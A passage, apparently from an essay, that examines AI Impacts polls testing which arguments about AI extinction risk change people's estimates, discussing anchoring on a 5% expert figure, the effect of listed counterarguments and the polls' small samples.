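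The control argument was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. This is a reason for caution about the Seismic ranking, which also relies on what people say they find compelling.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. According to a reader's comment on the post, it told people that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. The reader guessed that people had first given a higher figure than they really believed and then moved it towards 5%. This is plausible, since the first estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. If the reader is right, the same probability could alarm someone who had never considered the risk and reassure someone who had imagined worse.

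AI Impacts also came close to testing the effect of expressed doubt, though it did not set out to. Its first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In later polls, after the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The comparison is rough because a list of objections is a stronger admission of doubt than a hedge, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to see the list.

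Nobody saw the expert argument with a different number, a range, or the word "substantial" alone. In the largest poll, only about 45 people saw each argument, too few to compare such versions. The questions were also about the risk and the argument, so the answers don't show whether naming 5% made people trust the experts more or less.
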